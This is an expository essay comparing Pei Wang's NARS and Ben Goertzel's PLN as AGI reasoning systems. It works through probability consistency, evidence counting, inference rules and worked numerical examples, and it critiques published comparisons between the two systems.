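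A system that uses probabilities can make Goertzel's three figures for young people consistent in several ways. It can raise P(young) to at least 0.2, lower P(young|male) to at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, or lower P(male) to at most 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The practical difficulty is that each number may also have served as a premise for other conclusions. Goertzel reported that Novamente handled such conflicts fairly well, but that his team was struggling to keep the corrections under control. The system could revise its premises to fit its conclusions, then revise the conclusions to fit the new premises, and go on until its probabilities were meaningless. The number of probabilities adds to the difficulty, since 10,000 concepts give about 100 million conditional probabilities as simple as P(young|male).

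Wang was right that exact consistency is unrealistic for a system with limited knowledge and computing power. Cox's theorem assumes consistency, so it doesn't apply to such a system. The Dutch book theorem still does, because it shows that agents with inconsistent betting prices can lose money for certain. Lacking the time to check its prices doesn't protect a system from that loss. Its best defence is that it can decline bets, and that a bookmaker would also need time to find the inconsistency.

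Wang's stronger argument is that a standard no system can meet may be the wrong one. Philosophers have the same disagreement about people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists reject complete consistency as a standard because nobody can check all their beliefs for it, though this reason is disputed. In his course notes *NARS as an AGI*, Wang holds that there are several standards of rationality, each suited to a certain type of system. For NARS, a conclusion is rational if the available evidence supports it.

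Wang used this idea to reinterpret well-known findings about human error. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge an event to be more probable if examples of it come to mind easily. NARS behaves similarly because it answers from the beliefs it can reach in time. Wang argued that such an answer may turn out to be wrong even though the system made no mistake in reaching it. He still considered it a real error to violate probability theory where it applies. He also considered the Bayesian approach better than NARS in the domains where he accepted that the approach works.

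### Can an unreachable ideal guide a real system?

Bayesians reply that a standard can be useful even if it can't be fully met. Suppose a program gives a probability of 0.2 that someone is a young man and 0.1 that the same person is young. It doesn't need a complete distribution to notice that the first can't be more probable than the second, and correcting the mistake has a benefit even if nobody offers the program a bet. One common measure of inaccuracy counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, then adds up the squared differences from the program's probabilities. Changing both probabilities to 0.15 lowers this total whether the person is a young man, young but not a man, or not young.

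| Person picked | Error with 0.2 and 0.1 | Error with 0.15 and 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young man | 1.450 | 1.445 |
| Young woman | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| Anyone not young | 0.050 | 0.045 |

The corrected numbers do better in every case, so the program can determine that the change is an improvement without any information about the person. This is good evidence that the ideal can guide a system that falls short of it.

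However, a change that makes the system's probabilities more consistent can make them less accurate. Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women are in fact young. The system could remove the conflict by cutting P(young|male) from 0.4 to 0.2, but that would replace its only correct figure for young people with a wrong one. To choose a good repair, it needs to know how well supported each number is, so Wang's point about keeping track of evidence applies here too. It also has to decide whether the repair is worth the time, and neither the Bayesian ideal nor Wang's standard of available evidence is enough by itself to decide that.

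### Davis's objection

Davis accepted the theorems' premises for the sake of argument and still thought the theorems gave little support to probabilistic AI. They establish only that some probabilistic model fits a consistent reasoner's judgments. A general model of k statements can need 2^k − 1 separate numbers, which is over a million for 20 statements and over a quadrillion for 50. A useful model needs far fewer, and the proofs give no reason to expect that such a model exists.

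Davis gave the example of a job test with ten questions and a pass mark of five. The employer makes offers to 90% of the applicants who pass and 10% of those who fail. A programmer can predict the outcome from the pass mark alone, without using probability, and be right 90% of the time. A straightforward Bayesian network that links each answer to the result needs 1,024 numbers and, by his estimate, about a million examples to learn them accurately. The programmer could also write the pass-mark rule as a probabilistic model, but that would add almost nothing to the rule.

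His other objection is that a reasoner can obey every axiom and still reach absurd conclusions. For example, people who don't know that all Roman Catholic priests are men might see photographs of 11 priests, all male. One model starts with a probability of 0.1 that all priests are male, 0.1 that none are, and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over the proportions in between. After the 11 photographs, the probability that all are male has risen to 0.6. Another model treats each priest's sex as a separate coin toss, so the photographs give no information about other priests, and the next one is as likely to be a woman as before.

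The coin-toss model is ridiculous for priests but roughly right for the sex of babies born in Brazil. Both models are consistent, and Cox's theorem does not help choose between them. A Bayesian can combine them and use the evidence to weight each one, but Davis noted that the less the reasoner knows, the more complicated the model then becomes. This is awkward for a theory of reasoning with limited information. The point is close to Wang's complaint, although Davis was not arguing for NARS.

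He concluded that the theorems shouldn't be used to discourage research on alternatives, but he didn't question the practical success of probabilistic models. He agreed that someone with a well-founded and manageable model will generally do better by applying probability theory to it than by manipulating its numbers in some other way. If another method works better, something is probably wrong with the model.

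### Loosemore's doubt about both sides

Richard Loosemore, another contributor to the AGI list, questioned an assumption that Wang and Goertzel shared. Both designed systems whose numbers a person could interpret as probabilities or amounts of evidence. Loosemore asked them to suppose that human concepts interact through numbers with no such meaning, and that the mind works this way because no tidier system can be fully intelligent. A proof about interpretable numbers would then be little use for building a mind.

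Wang agreed that no manageable probabilistic theory could describe the mechanism Loosemore had in mind. But he thought the messy concepts might still follow a logic at a deeper level, very different from mathematical logic and probability theory. Goertzel doubted Loosemore's hypothesis because he saw the human brain as neither the only possible design for a mind nor the best one. He used probability for factual knowledge and other methods elsewhere, including evolutionary learning for skills and a simulated economy for allocating attention. Loosemore complained that everything Goertzel had said was compatible with the hypothesis being true or false. He was right, but he hadn't given any evidence that tidier systems must fail.

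## Do NARS and probabilistic systems reach different conclusions?

NARS and a Bayesian program agree when they only count evidence for a single statement. They can disagree sharply when they infer a new statement from two others, because the Bayesian program takes into account how common each kind of thing is and NARS does not.

### Counting evidence

Suppose a Bayesian program is estimating what share of crows are black. A common prior for an unknown share is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like imaginary observations. If the prior is symmetric and has a total weight of k, the program starts as though it had seen k/2 black crows and k/2 crows of other colours. After it sees n real crows, m of them black, its probability that the next one is black is

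(m + k/2) / (n + k).

NARS records the same crows as a frequency f = m/n and a confidence c = n/(n + k). Its expectation, the number it uses for choices, is then

c(f − 1/2) + 1/2 = m/(n + k) − n/(2(n + k)) + 1/2 = (m + k/2) / (n + k).

The two results are identical for any evidence. With k = 1 and nine black crows out of ten, both are 9.5/11, or about 0.86. Wang gave both forms of the formula in 2001 and pointed out the resemblance to the Beta result. Setting k = 2 corresponds to starting with every possible share equally likely, so NARS would then match the earlier Bayesian figures for the untossed coin.

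The two systems also agree when they combine evidence, because both add the counts. In Wang's example, NARS merges "nine of ten crows are black" with "three of four other crows are black" to get twelve of fourteen. NARS's expectation and the Bayesian program's probability both become 12.5/15, or about 0.83.

Wang found that the work of the statistician Peter Walley is even closer to NARS. Walley gives an event a lower and an upper betting rate instead of one probability. Under certain assumptions, these rates are m/(n + k) and (m + k)/(n + k), which are also the lowest and highest values that the NARS frequency could take after k more pieces of evidence.

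Wang still denied that NARS was a version of probability theory, partly because NARS uses a broader definition of evidence. An individual crow that is a bird counts in favour of "crows are birds", but so does a property that crows share with birds, such as having feathers. The Beta calculation assumes repeated trials of the same kind, and it isn't obvious that an individual crow and a shared property can be treated that way.

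### An attempt to derive NARS from probability theory

In 2008 a subscriber to the AGI list tried to extend the match to the rest of NARS by reading truth values as likelihoods. The likelihood of a statement is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, so calculating it doesn't require a prior. The subscriber gave each statement an unknown strength p between 0 and 1. If there are w pieces of evidence with frequency f, the likelihood of p is

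p^(wf) × (1 − p)^(w(1 − f)).

The likelihood is p⁹(1 − p) for nine black crows out of ten and p³(1 − p) for three out of four. Their product, p¹²(1 − p)², is the likelihood for twelve out of fourteen, so the reading fits the NARS revision rule exactly.

Induction and abduction were harder to derive. *NARS an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Project*, by Isaev and Hammer, gives an example of each. By induction, NARS infers "birds are swimmers" from "swans are birds" and "swans are swimmers". By abduction, it infers "gulls are seabirds" from "seabirds are swimmers" and "gulls are swimmers". The subscriber needed a probability distribution that linked the strengths of the two premises to the strength of the conclusion. Averaging over the premises had to give the result that NARS prescribes, for any amount of evidence. The subscriber wrote this as an equation, couldn't solve it, and asked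 the list for help.

The equation also mistakenly used 1 divided by the confidence in place of the amount of evidence for the conclusion. That value is always more than 1, but in NARS, a single induction or abduction never provides more than one piece of evidence. The failed attempt therefore doesn't show whether a correct version of the equation has a solution.

### How PLN uses probability

Goertzel instead kept the form of the NARS rules but replaced their arithmetic. In *AGI-Conference 2015 follow up*, a discussion started by Lofthouse (2015), Wang recalled that Webmind's reasoning module was a customized version of NARS, and that the company tried and failed to reinterpret it in terms of probability, at one point giving the job to Shane Legg. Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues write in *Probabilistic Logic Networks* that PLN began in a collaboration with Wang to create a probabilistic counterpart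 to NARS.

The simplest truth value in PLN also has two numbers, a strength (an estimated probability) and a confidence. But PLN, unlike NARS, assigns each term a probability, which is the chance that a random object in the context falls under it. "Cat" has a higher term probability than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but a much lower one in astrophysics.

PLN uses term probabilities to turn statements around. By Bayes' rule, the share of birds that are swans equals the share of swans that are birds, multiplied by P(swan)/P(bird). PLN performs induction by reversing one premise in this way and then applying its deduction rule. For terms A, B and C, the standard version of that rule is

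P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B)).

The part before the plus sign covers the As that are Bs. The part after it covers the As that are not Bs, on the assumption that they are Cs as often as other things outside B are.

The swan example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 1% of the animals in a region are swans, 20% are birds and 30% are swimmers. All swans are birds, and all of them swim.

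- PLN first calculates that swans make up 0.01/0.20 = 5% of birds. It assumes that the other 95% swim as often as other animals that aren't swans, which is 0.29/0.99, or about 29%. Its strength for "birds are swimmers" is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.293 = 0.33.
- NARS gives "birds are swimmers" a frequency of 1, because the only birds it has considered all swim. If both premises have a confidence of 0.9, the conclusion has a confidence of 0.45 and an expectation of 0.72.

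PLN and NARS would lead to opposite bets on whether a random bird swims. PLN relies mostly on the figure for animals in general, so its answer could be badly wrong if birds are unusual. NARS relies entirely on swans, but its confidence in the conclusion is low. Two equally strong examples of birds that don't swim would lower its expectation to 0.38.

### Is this dude Ben?

In September 2008 Goertzel sent the AGI list two inferences that he thought showed a weakness in NARS. In the first, Ben has written a book on AGI and so has this person, so perhaps this person is Ben. In the second, Ben is odd and so is this person, so perhaps this person is Ben. Far fewer people have written books on AGI than are odd, so the first inference should be much stronger. Goertzel said that PLN would give the first a much higher strength and NARS would treat the two alike.

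Wang replied by working through the example, giving all four premises a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The NARS abduction rule gives both conclusions a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.81/(0.81 + 1) = 0.45, as Goertzel had said. But Wang pointed out that NARS did not yet have the information that AGI authors were rarer than odd people.

He then supposed that there are 100 AGI authors and 1,000,000 odd people. If NARS has no reason to favour one author over another, it can give "an AGI author is Ben" a frequency of 0.01. It could also learn this from experience, if one in a hundred of its many encounters with AGI authors is with Ben. From "this dude is an AGI author", it can now deduce that this dude is Ben with a frequency of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.81. NARS can't merge this with its earlier conclusion, because both depend on the same statement about the dude, so it keeps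 the one with the higher confidence.

| | Shared authorship | Shared oddness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NARS, before the population figures | frequency 1, confidence 0.45 | frequency 1, confidence 0.45 |
| NARS, after the population figures | frequency 0.01, confidence 0.81 | frequency 0.000001, confidence 0.81 |
| PLN, with the same figures | strength 0.01 | strength 0.000001 |

The PLN figures come from Bayes' rule. Since Ben is certainly an AGI author, the probability that an AGI author is Ben is P(Ben)/P(AGI author), which is 1/100.

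Wang admitted that he had taken a shortcut with the confidence of 0.81. The deduction rule he published in 2001 gives that value, but the rule in *NAL Specification*, a formal description of the logic behind NARS, also multiplies the confidence by the frequencies of both premises. The confidence would then be 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081, and NARS would keep its original conclusion that the dude is Ben. Wang explained that NARS reaches strong negative conclusions through negation. If it starts from "an AGI author is not Ben", with a frequency of 0.99, it deduces that the dude is not Ben with a confidence of 0.99 × 0.81 = 0.80. The example still works, but the system has to put the information in negative form.

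Wang took the example to show that NARS needs less information to start reasoning. PLN can't draw either conclusion until it has term probabilities or assumes some, whereas NARS can form a tentative belief and override it later. In his view, what PLN calls induction and abduction are forms of deduction that need more evidence at the start. He didn't claim that NARS always gives better results.

Wang showed that NARS can reach Goertzel's answer, but its tentative belief before it has the population figures is poor. Its expectation is 0.72 in both cases, so it would pay up to 72 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if an odd stranger turns out to be Ben. PLN would need a figure for the number of odd people, but even a terrible guess would give a better answer. If it guessed 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, its answer would be 0.001. Wang's defence works best when a system can't even roughly guess how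 common something is, which is rarely the case for people or birds.

### Goertzel's 2024 comparison

In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, Goertzel (2024) examined the case most favourable to Wang, in which PLN's term probabilities are very uncertain. He multiplied the strength and confidence in each truth value and called the product the "power" of a conclusion. He argued that in this case PLN's formulas reduce roughly to multiplying the premises' strengths and multiplying their confidences.

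For deduction and induction he used premises with strengths of 0.6 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.9. PLN's power is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.302. For abduction he used strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 and confidences of 0.7 and 0.6. The table gives his results, followed by two recalculations for NARS.

| Power of the conclusion | PLN | NARS, Goertzel's figures (k = 0.5) | NARS, same formulas with k = 1 | NARS, newer deduction rule and published premise order, k = 1 |
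| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.072 |

Goertzel concluded that the two systems often assign nearly the same power to a conclusion, although they divide it differently between strength and confidence. The match is much weaker than his figures suggest.

The near-perfect agreement on induction depends on his choice of k. In his formulas, the NARS power equals the PLN power divided by 0.504 + k, so the two are almost equal when k = 0.5. But k is usually 1. Wang made 1 the default in 2001, Isaev and Hammer use it in their definition of confidence, and López-Astorga (2026) calls it the most common choice. With k = 1, the power of an inductive or abductive conclusion is always lower in NARS than in simplified PLN, by up to half. The gap is widest for the strongest premises.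 If both premises have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, simplified PLN gives 0.81 and NARS gives 0.45.

For deduction, Goertzel used the 2001 rule, under which the power of the conclusion is always the product of all four numbers. The rule in *NAL Specification* and in Isaev and Hammer's slides is f = f₁f₂ and c = f₁f₂c₁c₂. It gives a frequency of 0.42, the same as PLN's strength, but a confidence of 0.302, compared with PLN's 0.72. With this newer rule, the strengths agree but the powers differ, the reverse of what he reported. He also swapped the roles of the two premises in induction and abduction, though correcting this changes the results only slightly.

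Goertzel's simplification of the PLN deduction rule has problems too. It drops everything after the plus sign because he considers the value of that part too uncertain to matter. But that part can't be negative, because the Bs that are Cs can't outnumber all the Cs. Leaving it out therefore makes the strength too low unless it is zero. For example, if B and C both have a term probability of 0.5, the full rule gives a strength of 0.54 instead of 0.42. Goertzel acknowledged that his approach was approximate and that a rigorous comparison would need extensive calculation or simulation.

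Power is also an odd thing to compare. Goertzel wrote that NARS uses the product of frequency and confidence as its expectation, but Wang defines expectation differently, and the product is the lower end of the NARS frequency interval. The product is zero both for a statement with no evidence and for one that has failed a thousand tests, while Wang's expectation is 0.5 for the first and close to 0 for the second.

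Goertzel said the resemblance disappears when PLN is confident about its term probabilities. The two systems then generally reach extremely different conclusions in individual inferences, especially in induction and abduction, where PLN relies heavily on Bayes' rule. The swan example is one such case. He thought a useful comparison would then have to be between the overall conclusions each system draws from a large amount of data.

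### Which answers are wrong?

Goertzel had apparently tried something like that already. According to Lofthouse, who worked on NARS, Goertzel programmed its rules in about 2005 and tested them against a probabilistic approach on several datasets. He concluded that deduction worked roughly as expected but that induction and abduction were wrong. Lofthouse told him that the results were out of date because Wang had redesigned the rules in 2013. That is a poor answer because the induction and abduction formulas in Isaev and Hammer's slides are the same as Wang's from 2001. Of the three rules, only deduction changed, and Goertzel had mostly accepted that one.

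Lofthouse also argued that judging NARS by probability theory made no sense, because Wang did not design it as a probabilistic logic. He added that a NARS system that needed precise probabilities could use a separate tool, as people do. However, he took seriously Goertzel's worry that repeated induction and abduction would gradually fill the system with nonsense, and thought the NARS team should investigate it.

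Wang turned the criticism back on PLN, which allows inconsistent probabilities and fills gaps with rules of thumb. He thought Goertzel therefore couldn't claim to have based it on probability theory, or call it an approximation without saying how far its results might be from the correct ones. Wang's main complaint was that PLN never clearly defines what a strength means, so different formulas rely on different interpretations. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that they add rules of thumb wherever probability theory doesn't yet offer a practical method, but this doesn't provide the measure of error Wang asked for.

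Wang has continued to develop NARS separately from probability theory. The second edition of his *Non-axiomatic Logic* (2025) expands the lecture notes he published in 2013 into a 360-page textbook. The publisher still describes the logic as a framework for systems with insufficient knowledge and resources, and Wang lists the book as the formal and up-to-date account of the logic. The book therefore appears to present the same approach more fully.

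In 2015 Wang asked what standard could decide between the two systems when they give different answers to the same problem. For a question like whether birds swim, one reasonable standard is to have both systems predict whether each of the next hundred birds swims, and count the mistakes. The test would have to include cases where the term probabilities are missing or wrong, because Wang designed NARS for those cases.
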